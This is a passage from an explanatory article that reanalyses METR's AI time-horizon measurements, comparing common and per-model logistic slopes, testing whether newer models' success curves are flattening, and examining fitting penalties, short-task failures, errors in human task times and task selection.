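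The common slope gave better 80% horizons under all three weightings. This result matters most for the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. Nguyen and Fithian adopted the common slope as their baseline and kept it in their improved models, which allow a curved relationship between difficulty and human time.

Winning on eleven of twelve scores is weaker evidence for the common slope than it sounds, because the scores all use the same runs. They also overlap by construction, since squared error is a kind of average of the horizon scores over all success rates. Nguyen and Fithian don't report margins for this comparison, so the common slope may have won narrowly. And because the runs come from METR, the replication confirms Barry's analysis but adds no independent evidence about the models.

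A common slope also has a precedent in item response theory, the statistics behind standardized tests, which usually gives each question its own slope and lets test takers differ only in ability. Kwa and colleagues instead gave each model its own slope, partly because they had far fewer models than tasks and so needed fewer parameters. If the steepness mostly reflects how well human time predicts difficulty on a given set of tasks, all models should have similar slopes on the same suite, and their slopes should shift together when the suite changes. Ratios can be compared between the suites for ten models, and eight of those ratios shifted in the same direction.

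### How a common slope can win when the true slopes differ

Better predictions from a common slope do not prove that the true slopes are equal. Separate estimates for each model are right on average but noisy, because each depends on one model's results. A common slope is a steadier estimate but slightly wrong for every model. Statisticians call the steady error bias and the noise variance, and the method with the smaller total error from the two predicts better.

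Suppose ten models have a true slope of 0.60 per doubling and ten have a true slope of 0.50, so their horizon ratios are 5.0 and 6.8. Suppose also that each estimated slope has a standard error of 0.06. That is plausible because the published slopes have a standard deviation of about 0.06 on TH1.1 and 0.09 on TH1.0. This spread includes both noise and any real differences between models.

| Method | Error from bias | Error from noise | Total squared error |
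|---|---|---|---|
| Separate slope for each model | 0 | 0.0036 | 0.0036 |
| Common slope of about 0.55 | 0.0025 | 0.0002 | 0.0027 |
| Each slope pulled 60% of the way to the average | 0.0009 | 0.0007 | 0.0016 |

The common slope has a quarter less error than the separate slopes, even though it is wrong for all twenty models. Among models with the same 50% horizon, those with flatter curves have 80% horizons 27% shorter than the others, but the common slope would give them all the same 80% horizon.

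The last row shows that a partial pull would beat a common slope if the true slopes differed as in this example. Barry found that it did not. But with tasks spread evenly over eight doublings on either side of the 50% horizon, the three methods would differ by less than 0.0002 in average squared error, while Gulyas reports a score of about 0.12 for the logistic fit on held-out data. About 80 task families are probably too few to rank methods reliably when they are that close.

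Under the same assumptions, the comparison between common and separate slopes would still favor a common slope if the slope fell steadily by up to about 0.19 over the twenty models, for instance from 0.65 to 0.46. That fall would raise the horizon ratio from 4.4 to 8.1, and the 80% horizon would lose almost 0.9 doublings relative to the 50% horizon. Over the three years that TH1.1 covers, with the 50% horizon doubling every 131 days, the 80% horizon would double about every 146 days. The slope fell less than half as much from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on TH1.0, from about 0.65 to 0.57.

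A recent change in slope would be even easier to miss, because the score averages over all models. If seventeen models had a slope of 0.58 and the newest three had 0.42, a common slope would still predict better overall. But the newest three would have a horizon ratio of nearly 10, and a forecast for the next model should start from that ratio.

Fitting a slope that changes linearly with release date would test for drift more directly. It adds only one parameter to the common-slope model, instead of one for each AI model, so it adds much less noise. In the twenty-model example, a total drift of 0.09 would be twice its standard error, while the other comparison could miss a drift more than twice that large. Neither Barry nor Nguyen and Fithian tried this. They compared a common slope with a separate, unconstrained slope for each model, and none of their fits uses the release date.

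## The case that newer models have flatter curves

Much of the support for the idea that newer models have flatter curves comes from one measurement. On 19 December 2025 METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest it had published. The model's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, five minutes shorter than that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR attributed the gap between Opus's 50% and 80% horizons to a flatter logistic curve, because Opus had succeeded disproportionately on longer tasks.

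The 50% figure for Opus 4.5 was very uncertain. METR's 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and METR thought the upper end was probably noise from limited test data, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR had reported an interval of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the two intervals overlap from 1 hour 49 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

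Opus 4.5 passed about a quarter of its runs on tasks of two to four hours and about half on tasks of four to sixteen hours, according to readers' counts from METR's plots. A downward-sloping curve cannot match a success rate that rises with task length, so the fitted curve is shallow, with predicted success rates of 57% at three hours and 43% at eight.

### Slopes against release dates

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argued that success curves were flattening before the Opus 4.5 result came out, and later added the new model in an addendum. The author fitted a straight line to the models' slopes against their release dates. For OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 onwards, release date accounts for about 30% of the variation in slope (R² ≈ 0.3). In the comments, the author gave a p-value of about 0.04, meaning that a trend at least this strong would appear about 4% of the time if slopes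 were not really changing over time. The trend across all companies became statistically significant only when Opus 4.5 was added.

The author concluded that model curves are flattening towards the human curve, which has a slope of 0.38 per doubling. If the trend continues, they will reach that slope in about 2029, though the error bounds are large.

A commenter objected that the ratios do not rise or fall steadily. Among the twelve OpenAI models the commenter listed, the horizon ratio starts at 3.5 for GPT-3.5, then fluctuates between 4.3 and 6.8, ending at 5.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Before Opus 4.5, the two highest ratios belonged to other companies' models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Grok 4.

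The author replied that the trend is noisy but real. The p-value is based on METR's own slopes and release dates and excludes smaller models such as o4-mini. The author attributed the noise to developers trying to make models better overall, which doesn't push the slope steadily in one direction. A new model can gain more from a higher success rate on short tasks than it loses from a slightly steeper curve.

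The trend in the commenter's ratios depends on the first model, GPT-3.5. If the ratios are converted to slopes per doubling and plotted against release date, the fitted line falls by about 0.03 a year, with an R² of 0.22. Without GPT-3.5, the line is level, so OpenAI's curves did not flatten across the other eleven models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. GPT-3.5 is also one of the weakest data points, because METR tested a stand-in for the original model. The commenter had already left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, partly for similar reasons, and conceded that one could argue for leaving out GPT-3.5 too.

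### Where a model's curve crosses the human one

The post mainly proposes a different kind of time horizon. METR's time horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50% or 80%, but people also fail more often on longer tasks. Extending METR's human curve to month-long tasks gives a success rate of only about 3%. The post therefore argues that there is no reason to require a 50% success rate from a human-level AI at that length, and it compares each model with METR's professionals instead.

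The human-relative horizon is the task length at which the model's curve crosses the human curve. The model is more reliable than the professionals on shorter tasks and less reliable on longer ones.

In log-odds, both curves are straight lines:

log-odds of success = a − b × log2(t)

Here t is the human time in minutes, b is the slope per doubling, and a is the log-odds of success on a one-minute task. Setting the two lines equal gives the crossing point H:

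log2(H) = (a of model − a of humans) / (b of model − b of humans)

For the professionals, a is about 2.51 and b is 0.38. For GPT-5, a is about 4.15 and b is about 0.584. The differences are 1.64 in a and 0.204 in b. Dividing the first by the second gives a log2(H) of 8.0, so H is 256 minutes. The post gives about four and a half hours, using unrounded values. GPT-5's 50% horizon is about half as long.

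The post finds that the human-relative horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. If both doubling times held, the human-relative horizon would reach one month in December 2026 and the 50% horizon would reach it in November 2030.

Most of the difference in speed comes from how the two horizons are defined. Suppose the slope stays at 0.58 and a model's log-odds rise by 1 at every task length. Its 50% horizon grows by 1/0.58, or 1.7 doublings. The point where its curve crosses the human curve moves by 1/(0.58 − 0.38), or 5 doublings, because human success also falls as tasks get longer, so the model's lead in log-odds shrinks by only 0.20 per doubling. The human-relative horizon therefore grows 2.9 times as fast, and a doubling time of 6.8 months becomes about 2.3 months even if no model's curve flattens. Flattening would only have to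 explain the remaining drop from 2.3 to 1.9 months.

Flattening matters much more as the two slopes get close, because the difference between them is the denominator of the formula, and H goes to infinity as that difference shrinks to zero. The post therefore also fits a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity on a particular date. The author compared it with the exponential using Akaike weights, which divide the support between competing curves after a penalty for extra parameters. The hyperbolic curve got 0.99 of the weight for the human-relative horizon, but the exponential did slightly better for METR's 50% horizon, with 0.55. The author warns that these weights depend heavily on which models the comparison includes.

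Claude Opus 4.5 then came close to the infinite case. Its slope on TH1.0 is 0.40 and its a is about 3.27:

log2(H) = (3.27 − 2.51) / (0.40 − 0.38) = 0.76 / 0.02 = 38

Thirty-eight doublings of one minute make 275 billion minutes. With unrounded values, the post gets 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it gets 440 minutes. The author cautions against reading much into the larger number because it depends on extending both curves to task lengths where people and models would almost always fail.

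The next table keeps the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes and changes only the slope.

| Slope of Opus 4.5, per doubling | Human-relative horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | about 460,000 years |
| 0.42 | 16 years |
| 0.45 | 71 days |
| 0.50 | 6 days |
| 0.58 | 38 hours |

With a slope of 0.37, the model's curve would be above the human one at every relevant length, so there would be no human-relative horizon. Slope estimates from METR's data are not precise enough to distinguish 0.40 from 0.45. Zhao's refit of the same suite gives Opus 4.5 a slope of about 0.69 and a 50% horizon of 132 minutes, which would make the two curves cross at about three hours.

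### A stronger human baseline

The post accepts that METR's professionals had little incentive to finish long tasks, and tests the effect of a better baseline. The main test assumes that people complete half of the 16-hour tasks, which lowers the human slope from 0.38 to about 0.25.

The human-relative horizon of Opus 4.5 drops from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes, while that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max drops from 440 minutes to 39.4 and is now the longer of the two. The difference in slope between Opus and the humans rises from 0.02 to about 0.15, so the model's success on short tasks counts for more. On one-minute tasks, the fitted curves give Opus 4.5 a success rate of 96% and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max between 98% and 99%. The flat curve of Opus 4.5 reflects weaker results on short tasks as well as stronger results on long ones.

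The forecast date is less sensitive to the human baseline than the horizon is. Under the hyperbolic fit, made before the Opus 4.5 result, models overtake METR's actual baseline at every task length on 2 September 2026. If people complete half of the 16-hour tasks, the date moves to 28 December 2026, and if they complete 80%, it moves to 16 April 2027. The author takes this as a sign that the forecast holds up even if the baseline is poor. But all three dates assume that the horizon will keep growing hyperbolically, which is the point in dispute, and changing the human baseline does not test it.

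The human times are another weakness, because METR calculates them only from successful attempts. If three out of four professionals fail a task, its length is based only on the fourth's time. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the failed attempts, the models' time horizons rose by 28% to 47%. The human-relative horizon uses the same task lengths, and its author lists this as a problem the measure does not solve.

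### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

*how to game the metr plot* points out that the best models' 50% horizons lay between one and four hours in 2025, and that only 14 tasks in METR's original suite take a person that long. Most of them are machine-learning tasks or cybersecurity contests in which the player has to find a hidden string of text. Descriptions of the tasks are public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar ones, perhaps without meaning to. The post argues that one or two extra successes are enough to lengthen the horizon significantly.

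A few tasks can strongly affect a model's estimated time horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of its runs on tasks of one to two hours, yet METR gave it a 50% horizon of just under an hour because it failed every run on tasks of two to four hours. There were only six such tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests, and the post's author suspects that Anthropic had avoided training its models for that kind of work.

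Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 were both weak on tasks of two to four hours, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet has one of the lowest ratios on TH1.0, 3.7, and Opus 4.5 has the highest, 10.6. Those tasks were beyond Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon, so failing them made its curve steeper. They were in the middle of Opus 4.5's range, and it did better on longer tasks, which made its curve flatter.

METR staff, speaking for themselves, replied in the post's comments. One refitted the data with a straight line instead of the logistic curve and still found exponential growth. That commenter attributed the growth to task lengths being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores rising at a roughly steady rate. Another, an author of the original paper, disputed parts of the post but agreed that the limited number and range of tasks is among the main reasons people overrate or misread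 time horizons. A third commenter estimated the 50% horizons with a method that assumes no particular curve and found a similar trend, with somewhat wider intervals.

These replies defend the growth of the 50% horizon, which does not depend much on the slope. The post itself assigns every model the same slope of 0.7, uses only each model's overall accuracy on the suite, and recovers the same exponential trend. The 50% trend could therefore look just as regular whether or not the curves were flattening.

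The few long tasks matter more for the slope. One commenter compared Opus 4.5 with the trend among earlier Claude models, separately for each range of task lengths. Its success rate was about a month ahead of trend on tasks of two to four hours, about on trend on tasks of four to eight hours, and about three months ahead on tasks of eight to sixteen hours. The commenter estimated that the model was one or two months ahead overall, and attributed much of its apparent four-and-a-half-month lead to the curve fit.

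### The measurements of 2026

METR's larger suite, TH1.1, at first made the case for flattening look stronger. The eleven models in its series before Opus 4.5 have ratios between 5.0 and 6.7, and the next four all have higher ones: 7.6 for Opus 4.5, 7.2 for GPT-5.2, 8.3 for GPT-5.3-Codex and 10.3 for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5's ratio was closer to the other models' than it had been in TH1.0, but it was no longer the only high one. The four models come from two companies, and Zhao's separate refit also gives high ratios for the last three.

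The 80% horizon fell behind the 50% horizon between November 2025 and February 2026. The longest 50% horizon tripled, from just under four hours for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to twelve hours for Opus 4.6, while the 80% horizon of the same two models grew only 1.7-fold, from 41 minutes to 70.

The next three models ended the run of flatter curves. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a ratio of 3.9, the lowest on the suite, and GPT-5.4 has 6.3. Claude Mythos Preview has a ratio of at least 5.2, which would be about half that of Opus 4.6 if Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is near 16 hours. In a linear fit to the fifteen models up to Opus 4.6, the slope per doubling falls by about 0.02 a year. Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 reduces the fall to about 0.005 a year, and also adding Mythos Preview at its steepest possible slope reduces it to almost zero. METR's mistaken penalty made the older curves slightly too flat, so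 a consistent refit would probably show a somewhat larger fall.

The human-relative horizon became even more erratic. The models' curves would cross METR's original human curve at about 25 hours for Gemini 3.1 Pro, one week for GPT-5.4 and roughly 18 million years for Opus 4.6. METR measured all three on the same suite, and they were released within about two months of one another. None of them has a curve as flat as the human one.

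Mythos Preview weakens the claim of a steady trend toward flatter curves but does not refute it. Its 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes is 4.5 times that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and its 50% horizon is at least 4 times that model's. If the true 50% horizon is close to 16 hours, both horizons grew by nearly the same factor in the five months between the two models, and the flat curves of the winter were a temporary departure. But METR's interval for the 50% horizon extends to 55 hours, and at 32 hours the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon would be the same as for Opus 4.6.

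According to *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, METR also tested an early version of Mythos Preview from February or March rather than the one Anthropic launched on 7 April. The UK's AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the two versions on some cybersecurity tests, and the post considers a similar gap in software engineering plausible. It predicts a 50% horizon of 40.3 hours for the launch version, well beyond what TH1.1 can measure. METR's figures for the early version therefore cannot establish how flat the launched model's curve is.

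## The case that the fitted slope is too uncertain to show a trend

The published slopes got flatter over the winter of 2025–26, mainly because of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. But a fitted curve can be too flat even if the model's reliability falls with task length just as it did for earlier models. METR's mistaken penalty flattened curves, and so do stray failures on trivial tasks, errors in the human times and the choice of tasks. These effects would not create a trend if they flattened every curve equally. They could flatten the newest curves most, because those models are close to the end of the task suite, but whether they do is an open question.

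Most of the evidence comes from Barry's March 2026 analysis for METR. It focuses on Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50% horizon METR had measured. Few tasks are longer than that horizon, so the modelling assumptions affect this model's curve more than any other's.

### The penalty on steep slopes

Until 3 March 2026, METR's code did not fit each curve by likelihood alone. It maximized

C × (log-likelihood) − β²

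with C set to 10. The log-likelihood measures how well a curve matches the results. The second term counted against a steep curve regardless of the results. METR's corrected code still contains this term, but C is now 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

The penalty changed the 50% horizon in different directions for different models. If β shrinks, the best-fitting h shifts so that the curve still predicts about as many successes as the model achieved. The curve therefore tilts around a point somewhere in the middle of the data. Call the human time at that point t₀ and the model's log-odds of success there L₀. Then

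ln(horizon at p) = ln t₀ + (L₀ − log-odds of p) / β

The effect of a smaller β depends on whether L₀ is above or below the log-odds of p, which are 0 for the 50% horizon and 1.39 for the 80% horizon. A strong model succeeds more than half the time at the tilting point, so its L₀ is positive and a smaller β lengthens its 50% horizon. A weak model has a negative L₀, so its 50% horizon shortens. The 80% horizon shortens unless the model succeeds more than 80% of the time at the tilting point. Barry's refits show the same pattern, including a tendency towards shorter 50% horizons for weak models.

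Wikipedia's *METR* article recorded the horizons of Opus 4.6 before the correction as 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 13.8. The correction lowered the ratio to 10.3. The curves from before and after the correction cross at tasks of about 2 hours 40 minutes, where both predict about 71% success.

The correction probably changed older models' ratios by as much. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgment in autonomous AI systems, gives METR's March 2026 time horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on TH1.0 as about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%. METR's earlier figures were 56 and 15 minutes. If the correction explains the difference, it lowered the model's ratio from 3.7 to about 2.8.

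Both ratios fell by about a quarter, although one model has a 50% horizon of one hour and the other of twelve hours. On a logarithmic chart, the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons narrowed by about 0.4 doublings for each model, so the penalty had widened both gaps by about the same amount. But β rose from 1.05 to 1.37 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and only from 0.53 to 0.60 for Opus 4.6. A line fitted to β against release date would therefore fall more steeply after the correction, which means the penalty had made the decline in β look smaller. This comparison uses rounded horizons and only two models, which were measured on different suites.

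METR's founder Beth Barnes and researcher David Rein discussed the mistake in an interview, *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, transcribed by The Transcript Desk. According to the transcript, the penalty had little effect while data were plentiful, but it flattened the curves and moved the 50% horizon as models approached the end of the suite. For the 80% horizon, by contrast, Barry notes that the correction changed earlier models' values more than recent ones'.

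### Failures on very short tasks

A logistic curve gives a strong model almost no chance of failing a trivial task, but models occasionally fail such tasks. These failures flatten the fitted curve, because a flatter curve makes them less improbable. The flatter curve predicts less success on tasks of an hour or two, where the model's 80% horizon lies, and more success on very long tasks, where there is little data to constrain the fit.

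To measure the effect, Barry changed every Opus 4.6 result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success and refitted the curve. Although the altered results are strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. The ratio between the two horizons is then about 4, and β is close to 1.

A few failures on short tasks can change the fitted slope a lot, because each failure affects the likelihood far more than a pass does. The corrected curve for Opus 4.6 gives a 2% chance of failing a one-minute task, while a curve with β = 1 and a 50% horizon of nine hours gives 0.18%. One failure lowers the log-likelihood by 3.9 on the flatter curve and by 6.3 on the steeper one, which favors the flatter curve by 2.4. Each pass favors the steeper curve by only about 0.018, so it takes around 130 passes to offset one failure.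 The suite has 66 single-step tasks, or 528 attempts at eight runs each. If they all took a minute and counted equally, four failures would cancel out the support for the steeper curve from all the passes.

A failure on a short task is much less surprising for a weak model than for a strong one. With the common slope that Barry estimated, GPT-4 would fail a one-minute task about 26% of the time and Opus 4.6 about 0.5%. A few such failures can therefore flatten Opus 4.6's curve while hardly affecting GPT-4's. Barry found that changing the short-task results lowered the 50% horizon substantially only for Opus 4.6.

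The same failures may explain some earlier flat curves. One reader of METR's plots noticed that Grok 4, which has a TH1.0 ratio of 7.1, failed tasks that take a person two seconds and two minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which has a ratio of 5.4, passed every task shorter than a minute.

A model could fail a trivial task because it made a mistake or because the task is faulty. An earlier METR note on the limits of time horizons warns that broken or unfair tasks could cap every model's success rate at, say, 98%. This cap would matter little for GPT-4, but it would flatten the curve of any model strong enough to reach it.

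Barry also tried multiplying every predicted success rate by 0.995, which leaves at least a 0.5% chance of failure on any task. The 0.5% is loosely based on research on human reliability, which suggests that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. Barry's results imply horizons for Opus 4.6 of about 11 hours 13 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 17 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 8.8. The ratio drops much less than in the 15-minute experiment, which also erased genuine failures on tasks of five or ten minutes. The ratio of about 4 from that experiment therefore shows how sensitive the fit is, but is not a better estimate of the model's true ratio.

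### Errors in the human times

Suppose several tasks take two hours, but METR records one as 40 minutes and another as six hours. A model's chance of success depends on how hard the tasks really are, so it does about equally well on both. Its success rate then appears to change little between 40 minutes and six hours, which makes the fitted curve too flat.

For a straight-line regression, the size of this effect is

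fitted slope = true slope × V / (V + N)

Here V is the variance of the true times on a logarithmic scale, and N is the variance of the errors. To estimate N, Barry compared the times of different professionals on the same task, and compared researchers' estimates with timed attempts. In four cases out of five, the error is at most a factor of 3 for one timed attempt and 4 for an estimate. The corresponding standard deviations are 0.78 and 1.05 in natural-log units. Averaging four timed attempts reduces the standard deviation to 0.39.

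The number of attempts per task therefore matters, and accounts of it differ. Nguyen and Fithian say about four is typical, with an expert's value used instead for 29% of tasks. In the comments under *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026), a LessWrong post that reanalyzes the data, Thomas Kwa of METR says tasks often have only zero to two attempts.

If task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one minute to 30 hours, V, the variance of the natural log of task length, is about 4.7. A model whose true ratio of 50% to 80% time horizon is 5 would appear to have a ratio of about 5.5 if METR had timed every task twice, and about 7 if it had estimated every task's length. A logistic curve flattens somewhat more than the formula predicts.

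METR has had to estimate the lengths of most of the longest tasks, so the errors in task length are largest in the range that determines where the strongest models' success rates drop to 50%. Errors of equal size at every length would instead reduce all models' slopes by about the same proportion. The longest recorded times are also likely to be too long, because extreme values in noisy data are often partly the result of error. This is why Barry expects noise to lengthen the strongest models' 50% horizons.

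The METR note on limitations also reports a concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that researchers may consistently overestimate or underestimate how long people need for long tasks. This could have led METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025. According to the note, adding random errors to the human times barely changed the original paper's results. But that paper's main result was the growth rate of the 50% horizon, which can stay the same even if every curve is too flat.

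Barry first tested the effect of long tasks by counting every task over eight hours as eight hours. This lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15% and had less effect on older models and on 80% horizons. For Opus 4.6, that would lower the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons to about 9. Some models' 50% horizons stayed above eight hours, so a few tasks with wildly overestimated lengths cannot be the whole explanation.

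### Adding noise to remove it

Barry's second test uses SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can remove unknown errors from the human times, but it is easy to add more and see what happens:

1. Multiply each recorded time by a random error. The errors are larger for estimated tasks and smaller for tasks that several people completed. Barry left the short single-step tasks unchanged.
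2. Refit the curve, and repeat for 200 random sets of errors at each noise level.
3. Fit an exponential curve to the change in the horizon as the noise increases.
4. Extend that curve backwards by the amount of noise already in the data, to estimate the horizon with no errors at all.

For Opus 4.6, adding as much noise as the data already contain raises the 50% horizon by a little over half on average. Extending this trend backwards, towards less noise, shortens the 50% horizon and slightly lengthens the 80% horizon, which lowers the ratio between them from 10.3 to 6.0.

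In Barry's simulations, adding the same amount of noise sometimes left the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. METR has only one set of human times, and the errors in that set could have had any of these effects. SIMEX removes the average effect, which may differ greatly from the actual effect of those errors.

The method also relies on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. Barry has to know the size of the errors in advance and assume that they are as likely to make a time too long as too short. The trend measured by adding noise also has to continue in the same way when noise is removed, where there are no data. Barry calculated only single estimates for each model because the method takes so much computing. Barry's rough estimate is that frontier models' 50% horizons should be about 30% shorter, with a possible range of 0% to 60%, and their 80% horizons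 about 20% longer, with a range of 0% to 50%.

Oddly, when Barry applied SIMEX to the fit with a single slope for all models, both horizons of Opus 4.6 fell by 6%, leaving their ratio at 5.2. Errors in the human times should flatten a common slope too, so removing them should make it steeper. Barry may have kept the slope at its original value in the refits, in which case this version does not test whether the common ratio of 5.2 is too high.

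In the comments on Moss's post, Barry describes a separate Bayesian analysis of the TH1.0 data that treats timed and estimated tasks apart and defines the horizons by timed tasks only. It gave recent leading models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. For Opus 4.5, doubling the 80% horizon alone would lower the TH1.0 ratio from 10.6 to a little over 5, though the analysis also raised many 50% horizons. Part of the difference from METR's results arises because Barry made the comparison before METR removed the penalty.

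### Which tasks the suite includes

Barry considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any choice in the analysis. The choice of tasks often moves a 50% horizon by a factor of two in either direction. METR's published intervals account for this by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and runs from the suite. But the resampling can only reuse tasks already in the suite, and none of them takes longer than 30 hours.

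A small change to the set of tasks can substantially change a model's estimated horizon. The instructions and solutions are public for one of the 66 single-step tasks, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench problems. Removing these 34 tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5–10%, but it lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%.

The five RE-Bench problems account for nearly all of that drop. Opus 4.6 also passed 83% of its runs on a public HCAST task in symbolic regression that Opus 4.5 had always failed. RE-Bench tasks involve optimizing machine-learning code, and Barry points out that Opus 4.6 is particularly strong at optimization generally. The five problems make up about a sixth of the tasks that take eight hours or more, so strength in one kind of work can raise the whole right-hand end of the curve even if the model is no better at other long tasks.

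For most recent models, leaving out the public tasks lowers the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon, so the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon rises. Opus 4.6 stands out less from the others without these tasks because its ratio falls.

### The range of ratios for Opus 4.6

The next table shows the results for Opus 4.6. For some horizons, Barry gives only the noise-corrected value and the percentage change, from which the uncorrected value can be calculated. Every row uses a separate slope for Opus 4.6 unless noted, and only the first row includes the penalty.

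| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the penalty | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 13.8 |
| Penalty removed | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 10.3 |
| Success rates capped at 99.5% | 11 h 13 min | 1 h 17 min | 8.8 |
| Without public tasks | 7 h 11 min | 51 min | 8.4 |
| Noise correction | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 6.0 |
| Noise correction, without public tasks | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min | 5.2 |
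| Noise correction and cap | 7 h 4 min | 1 h 25 min | 5.0 |
| Noise correction and cap, without public tasks | 5 h 9 min | 1 h 11 min | 4.4 |
| Common slope for all models | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 35 min | 5.2 |
| Common slope, without public tasks | 5 h 46 min | 1 h 5 min | 5.3 |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 h | just over 2 h | about 4 |

For Opus 4.6, the ratio of the 50% to the 80% time horizon ranges from about 4 to 13.8, depending on the analysis. METR's current ratio of 10.3 is near the top of that range, and every further change to the analysis lowers it. The common-slope fit predicts unseen results better, but it gives every model the same ratio by design, so its two rows are not evidence about the true slope of Opus 4.6. Each noise-corrected row is a single estimate, and its uncertainty is larger than the differences between those rows.

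### Whether older models are equally affected

Some of the errors that raise Opus 4.6's ratio also affect older models, so correcting Opus 4.6 alone does not prove that the trend is false. A fair comparison also has to correct an older model, and OpenAI's o3, released ten months before Opus 4.6, is a convenient choice. Barry found that errors in the human times made little difference to 50% horizons before Opus 4.5, but consistently lowered 80% horizons. If o3's 80% horizon should be about 20% longer, correcting for these errors changes the comparison as follows.

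| Horizon | o3, April 2025 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Doublings in ten months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, published | 121 min | 719 min | 2.6 |
| 80%, published | 24 min | 70 min | 1.5 |
| 50%, noise correction | 121 min | 458 min | 1.9 |
| 80%, noise correction | 29 min | 76 min | 1.4 |

In the published figures, the 80% horizon falls about one doubling behind the 50% horizon, but only about half a doubling behind after the noise correction. Errors in the human times could therefore account for half of the apparent flattening between the two models. But the figures for o3 still include the penalty. If removing it narrowed o3's gap by about 0.4 doublings, as it seems to have done for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the corrected difference would be about 0.9 doublings, and errors in the human times would account for only about a third of the flattening.

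Barry's range for the noise correction allows very different conclusions. If the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 needs no correction, most or all of the flattening remains. If it should be 60% lower, the model's ratio is about 3.8. That is below the noise-corrected ratio of about 4.2 for o3, but above the roughly 3.2 that o3 would have if the penalty were also removed. Little of the flattening would then remain.

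The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes mainly distorts older models' curves. A logistic curve fits poorly when a model's 50% horizon lies in that range, as it did for most models of the GPT-4 era. Such a model's success rate hardly changes across the range, which should make its fitted curve too flat. For the strongest models, the fits with and without a flat stretch are nearly the same. Correcting for the flat stretch would probably make the older curves steeper and barely change the newest ones, which would strengthen the case that curves have flattened over time.

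Models also tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so some errors cancel when METR compares one model with another. According to METR's note on limitations, this makes comparisons between models a bit more precise than the individual horizons. The benefit is smaller when the models are far apart in strength. For example, GPT-4's slope depends mostly on tasks of a few minutes, while Opus 4.6's depends heavily on tasks of several hours.

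Nearness to the end of the suite does not explain all the variation among recent models. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 have 50% horizons between 5 hours 42 minutes and 6 hours 34 minutes, so the shortage of long tasks should affect them about equally. Their ratios are 7.2, 8.3, 3.9 and 6.3. The penalty inflates the first two, but lowering them by a quarter, as for Opus 4.6, gives 5.4 and 6.2. After that adjustment, the ratios still range from 3.9 to 6.3, a difference of about two thirds of a doubling, among models released within about four months of one another.

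## Other curve shapes and the ratios they imply

Several curve shapes, including METR's logistic, fit the same results closely. The choice of shape affects the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons because each family of curves relates the two horizons differently. In the simplest family, the ratio between them is the same for every model.

### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI agent is equally likely to fail in each further minute of a task, where the minutes are those a person would need. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, calls this a constant hazard. Radioactive atoms decay the same way, so each agent has a half-life, which is its 50% horizon h. An agent that completes tasks of length h half the time completes tasks of length 2h a quarter of the time and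 tasks of length 3h an eighth of the time:

success = 2^(−t/h)

To find the 80% horizon, set the success rate to 0.8 and solve for t:

80% horizon = h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 × h

The 50% horizon is therefore always 3.1 times the 80% horizon. On a logarithmic chart, the 80% line is 1.6 doublings below the 50% line for every model. A logistic curve with the same ratio has a β of 1.22.

Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, drew the exponential curve over the success rates of six agents in the paper by Kwa and colleagues. It fit better than METR's curve for some agents, worse for others, and about as well overall, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. The exponential curve predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is a third of its 50% horizon. Ord found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was then a quarter, and judged the difference to be within the margin of error.

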